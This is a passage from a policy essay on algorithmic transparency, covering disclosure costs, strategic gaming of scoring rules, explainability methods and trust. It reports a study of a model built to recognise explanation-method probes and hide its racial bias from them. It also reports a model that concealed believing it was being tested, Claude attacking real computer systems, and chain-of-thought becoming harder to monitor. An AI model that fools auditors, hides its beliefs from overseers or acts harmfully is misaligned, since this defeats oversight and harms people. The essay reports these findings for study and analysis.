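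Rivals have benefited from such releases. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, whose Western developer could legally learn from Kimi, although OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the same use of their models' output. According to people quoted in aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, other Chinese companies start from DeepSeek's open models and do the later training themselves.

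It is harder to tell how much the releases cost the companies that made them. Chen and Li report that by September 2026, Chinese models had been more popular than American ones for 19 weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter, and a popular open model may not earn its developer much, since other companies can host it without paying the developer.

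Developers have moved both towards and away from open models. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has moved towards closed releases. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Most companies that give models away are behind the leaders, so they have less to lose and more need of attention. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would lose by publishing its best model.

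Publishing a training method seems to harm a developer much less, because rivals often work it out anyway. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, yet several companies produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. DeepSeek published R1's method, so anyone could use the basic approach, and Microsoft has since trained a model to develop reasoning from scratch in a similar way. The developer at Zyphra doubts that Microsoft managed to remove all existing reasoning text from its data.

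A lead of a few months can be valuable in this industry, so a developer that publishes its method early does give up some advantage. It gives up less if it waits until rivals have caught up. IBM, which disclosed the most of any company in the Index, still sells its models.

### What each disclosure saves a rival

The table ranks eight disclosures about a large language model from most to least useful to a competitor. The evidence is strong for the top of the ranking but thinner in the middle, where the order is partly a matter of judgement.

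| Rank | Disclosure | What a rival can skip | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained parameters | Nearly all the work | Computers to run the model |
| 2 | Visible reasoning, in bulk | Much of the computing power | A capable model and its own reinforcement learning |
| 3 | The training data themselves | Collecting and cleaning data, paying experts | A method and computing power |
| 4 | Training recipe | Some months of experiments | Data and computing power |
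| 5 | Source code | Some engineering | Data and computing power |
| 6 | Explanations of single decisions | Very little | Nearly everything |
| 7 | Compute used | Some guesswork about scale | Nearly everything |
| 8 | Evaluation results | Almost nothing | Everything |

Visible reasoning ranks second because distillation brings a several-fold saving, but rivals could get part of that saving from the answers alone. Training data is so valuable that firms that hire experts to write out solutions earn billions of dollars, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent Chinese companies distil because they lack good data, whereas those inside large technology groups can use records from the group's other businesses. These are reasons to protect the data itself, but a summary saying that a developer used public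 web pages, licensed text and synthetic data would save a rival nothing.

There is little direct evidence on how much disclosing source code helps competitors copy a model. For a large model, it probably helps less than disclosing the recipe, because competing developers already have software that can train one, and the code is no use without data and computing power. For a conventional program, such as the DNA laboratory's statistical tool, the code is the whole product, so disclosing it would help competitors more than any other disclosure.

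Explanations also rank higher for small models. A lender's scoring model may have only a few dozen weights, and exact numerical explanations could reveal all of them. An explanation of one answer from a language model reveals almost nothing about its billions of parameters, although millions of such explanations would amount to the bulk reasoning that ranks second.

Disclosing how much computing power was used to train a model would add little to what outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI puts R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. An official figure would be more accurate and might help a rival judge whether a method was efficient, but it wouldn't reveal how the method works. Rivals can learn from evaluation results what scores they have to beat, but not how to beat them. Companies publish these results to attract customers, as Moonshot did when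 it compared Kimi K3 with American models on 35 tests.

The claim is therefore true of trained parameters, the training data themselves and large amounts of a model's reasoning. It is also true of exact explanations if anybody can request an unlimited number of them from a small model. It is partly true of a new training recipe, since disclosing one could reduce the developer's lead. It is false or nearly false of error rates, test results, total computing power, general summaries of training data and the reasons a bank gives a single rejected applicant.

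## The claim that people will game a system they understand

Competitors could take advantage of a disclosure, and so could the people a model scores. If loan applicants learn what raises their scores, some will do those things whether or not they can repay. Once the model is public, it no longer predicts repayment well, and the lender approves more bad loans.

The best examples of gaming involve people with something to hide. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and because the figure is public, money launderers split their cash into smaller deposits. Congress made the splitting itself a crime in 1986. Tax agencies keep their formulas for choosing audits secret for a similar reason. If a cheat knew that deductions above 30% of income triggered an audit, they would claim 29%.

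People also game search rankings. Google's founders explained in 1998 that their system ranked a page partly by the links to it, and people then began buying and selling links. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, note that firms spend many millions of dollars a year trying to rise in search results. They also cite a quick search that suggested over 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score".

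### Gaming, improvement and correction

Some people respond to a rule by actually becoming more eligible, which is not gaming it. An applicant who learns that missed payments lower a score, and so starts paying bills on time, has become a better borrower.

People can also use a disclosure to correct a system's mistake. Suppose a nurse has paid rent on time for ten years but has never borrowed, and a lender's model rejects their loan application because they have no credit record. Once the nurse knows the reason, they get a credit card and pay it off each month. The nurse is no more reliable than before, but the model now correctly approves the loan.

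A decision-maker may resist disclosure even when people would respond in these useful ways. For example, an agency that must pay everyone who qualifies for a benefit saves money if fewer people learn how to qualify.

### Four conditions for gaming

Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure can cause serious gaming only if four conditions hold. The system must use an imperfect proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. People must be able to change the feature that the disclosure reveals. The change must be worth the effort and money it takes, and it must not make them more eligible. The table applies these conditions to three features that a lender might use to predict repayment.

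| Condition | Repayment history | Postcode | Type of email address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an imperfect proxy? | Yes, but a fairly close one | Yes | Yes |
| Can applicants change it? | Slowly | By moving house | In minutes |
| Is the change worth the cost? | Rarely, for people who struggle to pay | Rarely | Yes |
| Does it leave eligibility unchanged? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of gaming | Low | Low, if the lender checks addresses | High |

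Tobias Berg and colleagues (2020) found that customers' email addresses helped to predict which of them would fail to pay a German online shop. Together with other traces, such as the type of device a customer used, the email address predicted default about as well as a credit bureau's score. A lender would lose useful information if applicants learned about this and all switched to the best-scoring email provider.

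Lenders have little reason, by contrast, to fear that applicants will game postcodes. Few people would move house to get a loan, though some might borrow a relative's address if the lender didn't ask for proof. A postcode can also stand in for race, so the public has a strong reason to know that a lender uses it.

Some features fail the second condition because nobody can change their age or erase a past conviction. People may still lie about such things, but the lender can check. Gaming is also harder when a model combines hundreds of features, because an applicant who has read a full description may still not know which changes would help.

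The first condition matters most to Cofone and Strandburg, who argue that a very accurate proxy is usually hard to game. Suppose a charity wants staff devoted to community service. If it requires ten hours of volunteering, almost anyone can qualify in a weekend. If it requires ten hours a week for five years, few people without that devotion will bother, so the charity can safely publish the rule.

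There are exceptions. If only gang members visit a certain hideout, visiting it is an excellent sign of membership, but the gang can meet somewhere else as soon as it learns the police are watching. The sign was accurate only because of a habit the gang could drop at will. Many signs of fraud are probably like this.

### How a decision-maker can plan for gaming

A decision-maker who expects gaming can allow for it when writing the rule. Computer scientists call the study of this "strategic classification", after a 2015 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. *Strategic Classification* opens with the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school announces that it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books to help their children get in.

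The paper treats the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant:

1. Each person has features x, and a function h(x) gives the truth about them, +1 if they are qualified and -1 if they are not.
2. Jury publishes a rule f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (-1) any set of features.
3. Contestant can change x to some other features y, at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that makes f(y) - c(x, y) as large as possible.
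4. Jury applies f to the changed features. It is right if the result matches h(x), the truth about the original ones.

Going from -1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so a rejected person will change their features only if that costs less than 2. Jury takes this into account when choosing f.

Suppose a lender gives applicants a savings score from 0 to 100, their scores are spread evenly over that range, and only those who score 50 or more would repay. Applicants can inflate their scores, for example by borrowing from relatives for a week, and will pay to add just under 20 points. If the lender publishes a threshold of 50, everyone above 30 gets a loan, including the fifth of all applicants who score between 30 and 50 and would not repay. If it publishes a threshold of 70, only people who really score above 50 can reach it, so the lender makes no mistakes even though the rule is public and many people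 inflate their scores.

This accuracy requires good borrowers whose true scores are between 50 and 70 to spend an average of 1, half of what the loan decision is worth to them, to show that they are good borrowers.

The result also depends on everyone facing the same costs. Suppose half the applicants have richer relatives and pay only 0.05 per point, so they can raise their scores by almost 40 points. At a threshold of 70, applicants in this half with true scores between 30 and 50 get loans they won't repay. At 90, the lender refuses them but also refuses good borrowers from the other half. At any threshold from 70 to 90, 10% of decisions are wrong, and no other threshold does better.

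Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule for a family of simple costs, which includes the price of extra books. They proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding a rule that only has to be better than similar rules. These results describe worst cases, which a lender using a few well-understood features may never face.

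The 2015 paper also tested the approach on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. A spammer can easily add words or capital letters, but removing a web link or phone number defeats the purpose of the message. The researchers therefore modeled the first kind of change as easy and the second as hard. Their filter beat a standard one even when spammers changed little and the assumed difficulty of each change was somewhat wrong. But the researchers simulated the spammers' reactions, and real spammers may be more inventive.

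### When secrecy makes decisions worse

In the savings example, a lender that kept its rule completely secret would do even better. It could set the threshold at 50, nobody would know what to inflate, and good borrowers would spend nothing. But applicants can still guess at a secret rule from what happened to their friends. In Germany, campaigners collected people's credit reports to try to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the main credit bureau.

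In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study a lender that prepares for gaming and also keeps its rule secret. They define the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. If the difference is positive, the lender would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

Suppose the lender uses the threshold of 70 but doesn't announce it, and applicants believe it is 65. Those who really score between 50 and 65 raise their scores to 65 and stop, and those between 65 and 70 do nothing because they think they are already safe. The lender refuses all of them, although all would repay, so a five-point misunderstanding produces errors for 20% of applicants. If applicants believe the threshold is 75, only those between 50 and 55 give up, because 75 seems out of reach, and the error rate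 is 5%.

In this model, secrecy can only turn acceptances into refusals. Some of those refusals are correct, because the published rule would have accepted a bad risk, but they can't outnumber the published rule's total errors. Ghalme and colleagues use this to prove that publishing the rule is better whenever the share of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

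They also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American site where people lend to each other. When applicants knew the rule, a lender that had planned for gaming was around 84% accurate, about the same as an ordinary model that nobody gamed. When applicants had to learn the rule from a handful of other people's results, the lender's accuracy was about nine percentage points lower. Even after seeing 4,096 results, applicants misjudged the rule enough to lower the lender's accuracy by about four points.

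Applicants with few connections did worst, because they had fewer results to learn from. One simulated applicant would have got a loan by telling the truth. But nearly all the applicant's contacts had been refused, so the applicant changed the application to avoid the same result and was refused because of the change.

These results are strong evidence against keeping a model secret while also designing it to withstand gaming, but they don't show that publishing it is always better. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the "price of opacity" can be negative, meaning that secrecy can make the model more accurate. A lender could also adjust its model for secrecy if it could predict how applicants would guess. The Prosper test also measured accuracy against the site's own risk scores, not against whether borrowers repaid.

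*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2023), by Qiaochu Wang, Yan Huang and colleagues, gives another reason why a firm may gain from openness. In the paper's model, an employer uses some features that only correlate with being good at the job and others that make people better at it. Suppose a software company finds that good programmers often belong to chess clubs, and that a difficult course makes people better programmers. While its hiring rule is secret, able chess players get hired without taking the course. Once the rule is public, every applicant joins a chess club, so membership no longer distinguishes anybody. Able applicants now have to take the course to stand out, so the company can identify them more easily and ends up with better-trained staff.

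This works only if the course is easier for able applicants than for weak ones, and if the company can see who completed it. Applicants may be worse off, since they now pay for a course that some could previously skip. Carnegie Mellon University notes in its summary that the model also leaves out other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

A firm could also disclose part of a rule, for example by announcing several possible rules that include the real one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that choosing the best set to announce is NP-hard in general, so a firm would probably have to settle for a reasonable guess.

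### What people did when they knew the rule

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from Colombia, where the government scored households for poverty to decide who qualified for welfare. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) found that after local officials received the scoring formula, an abnormal number of households scored just on the eligible side of the cutoff. Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. There were also anecdotes of families "borrowing and lending children".

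This is strong evidence that gaming can be expensive. But the officials who administered the scores did much of the cheating, and they would have needed the formula, or something like it, to do their jobs. Manipulation was also less common in places with more newspapers and community organisations, which suggests that outside scrutiny helped restrain it.

An experiment in Indonesia by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues had a milder result. The government added a question about flat-screen televisions to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. In a later survey, households there reported owning 16% fewer of these televisions, presumably to look poorer. The researchers found no fall in television sales, so people had underreported their televisions rather than bought fewer.

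Björkegren and colleagues directly measured the effect of disclosure in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders often score borrowers by how they use their phones. The researchers built an app that recorded the same kind of data, then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had, for example, a high income. They also told some participants which behaviours the app used and how much each one counted.

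First, the researchers paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to find out how hard each was to fake. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra cent paid per text. They called only 0.5 more people during working hours for each extra cent paid per person called. Incoming calls and texts were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones. Gaming was 2.5 times easier for people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for those at the 10th.

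The researchers used these costs to build a second set of models that relied less on easily faked behaviours. Disclosing the rule reduced the ordinary models' performance by 23% on average, but the robust models' by only about 8%. These figures come from the paper's 2020 version. The researchers have since revised the paper, most recently as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

A loss of 8% could still be a lot of money to a lender. But participants had discussed how to change their behaviour, and the rules used only three features each, so the experiment made gaming unusually easy. Phone use was also a very weak guide to income, explaining about 2% of the variation. A model based on repayment history might have lost less.

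Disclosure can make people more honest. *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, reports eight studies of recorded job interviews. Interviewees who believed that an AI system would score them felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively than those who expected a human. When the researchers also explained what the system assessed, how and why, stress and deception fell to about the level found with human assessors. Such an explanation is probably much less useful to a cheat than a list of weights. The AI scores also did not distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones, and human assessors who saw the scores relied on them too much.

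Uber's drivers show that people can game a system that nobody has explained to them. Mareike Möhlmann and colleagues (2021) describe drivers using online forums to form coalitions against the software that assigns trips and sets fares. In 2019 a Washington television station reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together so that the software would detect a shortage and raise prices. Uber closed some of the loopholes by repeatedly updating the system. Uber's secrecy had not prevented the gaming, though it may have slowed its spread.

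### When secrecy is justified

Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best available, because a measure that would still work once disclosed would be too inaccurate or too expensive. Tax audit selection may be one such case. Ideally, a tax agency would examine every return closely, but it can afford to examine only a few, and taxpayers could easily remove many of the signs it uses to choose them.

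They would still require the decision-maker to explain why it can't use a measure that is harder to game, and they suggest examining the system's existing errors. If the system already approves many unqualified people and its operator has done little about that, the operator's sudden concern about gaming is suspicious. They also argue that gaming is no reason to hide a very poor measure, since people who respond to it are as likely to correct an error as to create one. This seems too strong for fraud detection, where publishing the rules of a poor filter that misses half of all fraud could make it miss nearly all of it.

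Systems can also be protected from gaming without secrecy. Thomas Dee and colleagues (2019) found that New York teachers had been raising pupils' exam marks to get them over the pass mark. The cheating stopped after reforms that ended the re-marking of papers just below the pass mark and moved marking out of pupils' own schools, even though the pass mark stayed public throughout. A tax agency can similarly audit some returns at random, so that no return is completely safe however much a cheat knows.

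Even where secrecy is justified, it usually needs to cover only the features people could fake, their weights and the thresholds. A tax agency can still publish how often it audits people at each income level and how many audits find nothing wrong. It can also say whether it is trying to recover the most money or to catch the most wrongly claimed credits. "Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" reported that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers more often, without giving cheats the audit formula. The agency can show the formula itself to an oversight body.

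### Secrecy against attackers

Unlike loan applicants, fraudsters and spammers can try again and again. Security engineers have long warned against "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. In 2008, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against depending on a secret design.

The advice against relying on a secret method fits encryption better than fraud detection. An encrypted message stays safe when everyone knows the method, because the sender keeps a separate key secret and can replace it if it leaks. A fraud filter has no key and relies on keeping its rules secret, so publishing them removes that protection.

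How long such a secret lasts depends on how easily an attacker can test it, so secrecy protects a tax audit formula much better than a spam filter. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above some threshold between 0 and 100. An attacker who tries 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range will find the threshold to within one point in seven attempts. A spammer with a few email accounts can do this in minutes, but a tax cheat gets one attempt a year, may wait years to learn the result, and risks a penalty each time.

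Secrets can also leak all at once, as in 2024, when about 2,500 pages of Google's internal documents on its search system became public, which the company confirmed were genuine. Operators can respond by changing the rules regularly, but in simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, models repeatedly retrained in response to manipulation sometimes improved slowly or never stabilized.

An operator can make probing harder by limiting the number of attempts, delaying the result or adding some randomness. These measures work whether or not the public knows about them, but they may also make honest users wait longer to learn why the system blocked a payment or a post. An email provider can reduce that harm by publishing what it counts as spam and how often it blocks legitimate mail, and by letting senders appeal to a person. Spammers would learn little from this that they couldn't learn by sending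 a few test messages.

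## The claim that machine learning is too complex to disclose usefully

Opponents of disclosure argue that machine learning is so complex that people would learn nothing useful from seeing how a system works. New and Castro cite Reddit's ranking code, because even expert programmers disagreed about what a part of it did. This argument conflicts with opponents' other argument, that applicants would game a disclosed rule, because applicants can game a rule only if they understand it.

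The argument combines three beliefs. The first is that nobody can explain why a large model gave a particular output. The second is that models people can understand will be less accurate, so requiring them would lead to worse decisions. The third is that the public couldn't use the information anyway.

### Explaining one decision

Many explanation methods change a model's inputs and record how the output changes, without looking inside the model. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants out of 100 and approves anyone who gets at least 60. One applicant owes $15,000, has made two late payments and scores 50. A typical applicant owes $5,000, has made no late payments and scores 70. To explain the 20-point difference, the lender also runs two invented applicants through the model.

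| | Debt | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | $5,000 | 0 | 70 |
| Invented applicant | $15,000 | 0 | 66 |
| Invented applicant | $5,000 | 2 | 60 |
| Rejected applicant | $15,000 | 2 | 50 |

The extra debt lowers the score by 4 points for somebody who pays on time (70 to 66) but by 10 points for somebody who doesn't (60 to 50). SHAP, one of the two best-known methods for calculating feature-importance scores, in effect averages the two drops and attributes 7 points to the debt. The late payments lower the score by either 10 or 16 points, so their share is 13, and the two shares add up to the full 20-point drop from 70 to 50. The other method, LIME, gets similar importance scores by making many random variations of the application and fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, with the variations most similar to the original counting most.

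The applicant would instead learn from a counterfactual explanation that either owing $10,000 less or having no late payments would have been enough. Nobody can undo a late payment, so the applicant can act only on the debt, even though it has the lower importance score.

Exact scores like these can help a competitor copy a small model, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, raises a more basic problem: she doubts they are true. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. An explanation can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data,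 a simple explanation could attribute a model's prediction that a Black defendant will be arrested to the defendant's race, even though the model never used race.

A dishonest company can also control what the explanation shows. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that rated defendants as high-risk purely because they were Black. They trained a second model to recognise the invented records that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP rely on, which look noticeably different from real ones. The combined system used race to judge real defendants but used an irrelevant feature for invented ones, so both methods made it look innocuous.

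This early result covers only two methods. It shows that cheating is possible, but not that honest lenders' explanations are usually this bad. The system rated Black defendants as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk, so an auditor who compared its ratings of real people by race would have found the discrimination at once, without any explanation of how the model worked.

### Looking inside large models

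Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model from its internal calculations. Their successes are real but mostly small. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of them come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, which are very different from an AI agent browsing the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that researchers may find one part of a model that retrieves a fact about Paris and miss other parts that contribute to the same answer. Even when they have confirmed a mechanism, they can't always use it to control the model's behaviour. The review treats these as open problems, not permanent barriers.

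Researchers can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard statistics of the time appeared to show brain activity that matched the emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods have the same fault, because they produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain the explanation is.

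Two leading AI companies have become less ambitious about fully understanding their models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks completely, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. The team now helps investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, often to work out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

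One of Anthropic's newer tools translates a model's internal state into ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the long list of numbers that makes up this state, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed their findings by other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable.

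Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may take this as an explanation. But the written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

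Nobody can yet give a complete and reliable account of why a large language model produced a particular answer. Partial accounts already help investigators, but they are still not good enough to give a rejected job applicant as the reason for the rejection.

### What operators can say about a model nobody understands

An operator can disclose a great deal about a model without being able to explain its outputs. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had learned to look for the word "portable" on the image. The word says which kind of machine took the x-ray, not what is wrong with the patient, though patients who are too ill to leave their beds are presumably more likely to need a portable machine. A hospital that was considering such a model could ask its developer for:

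- **The objective.** The model might predict what a radiologist wrote in a report, or what a later test confirmed.
- **The data.** The developer can say which hospitals, years and machines the images came from.
- **The tests.** The most useful result would be the model's accuracy at a hospital that supplied none of the training images.
- **The error rates.** These would include the share of pneumonia cases the model misses, for men, for women and for each type of machine.

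The test at another hospital could well have exposed the problem, because a model that relies on a printed word should do worse where staff label x-rays differently. Nobody would have needed to know what the network's parameters do. The same was true of the health-care product that predicted spending instead of need.

Tests can miss failures that occur only with unusual inputs, and chatbot users can type anything. Error rates also don't explain why a particular applicant was rejected, so US lending law requires lenders to give specific reasons as well. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders could not escape this duty because their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". It added that explanations based on approximations of a model, as LIME's are, might not be accurate enough to comply.

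O'Shaughnessy notes that the Bureau's attitude to algorithms has changed with the administration, but that the rules had made lenders cautious even before the 2022 statement and may have led them to prefer simpler models. Where people have a right to reasons, a model's complexity is therefore a good argument against using it rather than for withholding the reasons.

### Whether simpler models are less accurate

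That conclusion would have a serious drawback if simpler models made many more mistakes. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes the usual view that machine learning, and neural networks in particular, often involve a trade-off between performance and explainability. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, especially for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous arrests.

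Rudin's best-known example involves COMPAS, the risk score whose method Eric Loomis could not examine when a judge sentenced him. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS, given data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, produced this model for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
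2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers that share by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule most of them out, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

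On those data, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of wrongly predicting an arrest and of wrongly predicting none. A shorter form is also less likely to contain mistakes. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Most of those mistakes wouldn't change the decision, but Rudin reports that some have.

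This comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning than it may appear, because COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that a secret commercial product was no more accurate than a free list of rules. Rudin also cites studies in which complex and simple machine-learning models predicted reoffending about equally well. Similar accuracy doesn't make the short list fair, since it uses sex as a factor and relies on criminal records that may reflect biased policing, but anyone who reads it can see that and object.

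INSEAD Knowledge reports that researchers compared more and less explainable models on nearly 100 standard datasets, on subjects such as pricing, bankruptcy and medical diagnosis. The more explainable model was no less accurate on almost 70% of the datasets, but it was less accurate on the other 30% or so.

How accuracy is measured also matters. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained models for two public tasks. One used the records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know which to inspect. The researchers assumed there was only enough money to tutor a quarter of the students or inspect a quarter of the houses.

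| | Best complex model | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Students: all predictions that were right | 89% | 88% |
| Students: right among the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: all predictions that were right | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: right among the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

The overall difference was less than one percentage point before rounding. But the assessors only care about the quarter of houses they can visit, and the complex model was seven points better on those. If they used it to choose 1,000 houses to inspect, they would pick about 70 more of the right ones. The student figures are probably too high for both kinds of model, because the records accidentally included absences from the year the models were supposed to predict.

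Rudin also argues that understanding a model can help people make it more accurate, because they notice mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, choosing a different algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team improved its predictions much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

These results don't carry over to images or language. In a table, people have already done the hard work of choosing what to record, such as "previous offences", and a short rule can use those columns directly. An image is a grid of colour values, and no single value can show whether there is a tumour. In a sentence, the word "not" can reverse the meaning, depending on its position. A model has to learn which combinations of pixels or words matter, and large neural networks have their greatest advantage at this task. Rudin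 agrees that they perform much better on images, and argues only that researchers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. This makes New and Castro's example of a self-driving car a strong one.

Many public decisions still rely on data in tables. Bell and colleagues found that at least three-quarters of roughly 80 public-policy projects listed by one data-science organisation used such data. For these decisions, Rudin proposes banning complex models in certain high-stakes cases whenever a simple one performs equally well. A milder proposal would require any organisation that introduces a complex model to publish the accuracy of simple alternatives. That would settle the argument case by case. A county, for example, could decide whether 70 houses justify using a model that its assessors can't follow.

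### What people do with a model they can see

A simple model is only useful to the public if people can do something with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the most careful test of this so far, had a discouraging result. Across four experiments, 3,800 people guessed the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model worked, while others saw only its predictions. The models used either two features or eight but made practically the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they saw.

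People who saw the two-feature model's workings were the best at predicting its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. On average, participants would have done better by simply accepting the predictions for ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to get wrong. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the $350,000 figure were *less* likely to correct this mistake. In the third, everybody guessed the prices before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among people warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The most likely explanation is that the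 numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

This is good evidence that showing people a model's workings can backfire, though the remedy was only two sentences long. The participants were also members of the public doing a short online task with nothing at stake, and a tax assessor who used the same model every day might learn its weaknesses.

Bell and colleagues tested people with relevant work experience, 168 in education and 168 in property. Participants were asked to predict a model's output and name the feature that mattered most to it. On average, they did no better with simple models than with complex ones, and they found the simple ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important. However, everyone, including the people who used the complex models, received a summary of the model's purpose and the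 features that mattered most overall. The result suggests that a good summary can be as helpful as a full diagram, but not that people manage equally well with no information.

### Whether transparency builds trust

Advocates of transparency, including Le and Miyara, often promise companies that openness will win people's trust. Experiments give this claim only limited support. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course who marked each other's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the marks to allow for harsh and lenient markers. One group received only a final grade, another also received an explanation of the adjustment, and a third received the explanation and the original marks. The table gives their average trust in the grading, on a scale from 0 to 6.

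| What students received | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and original marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among disappointed students, the explanation raised trust, but also showing them the original marks removed the gain. Across all the students, the amount of information had no clear effect. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for a moderate amount of transparency. That may be right, but each figure for the disappointed students comes from a fraction of a group of 30 to 39 people. The explanation also presented the adjustment as a way of removing bias, and a neutral description might have been less reassuring.

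Disclosing AI use can reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported thirteen experiments, and in all of them people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the university's account of the work, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when a firm disclosed AI use to investors in its advertisements, and by 20% when graphic designers disclosed it to clients. Saying that a human had checked the work didn't prevent the fall.

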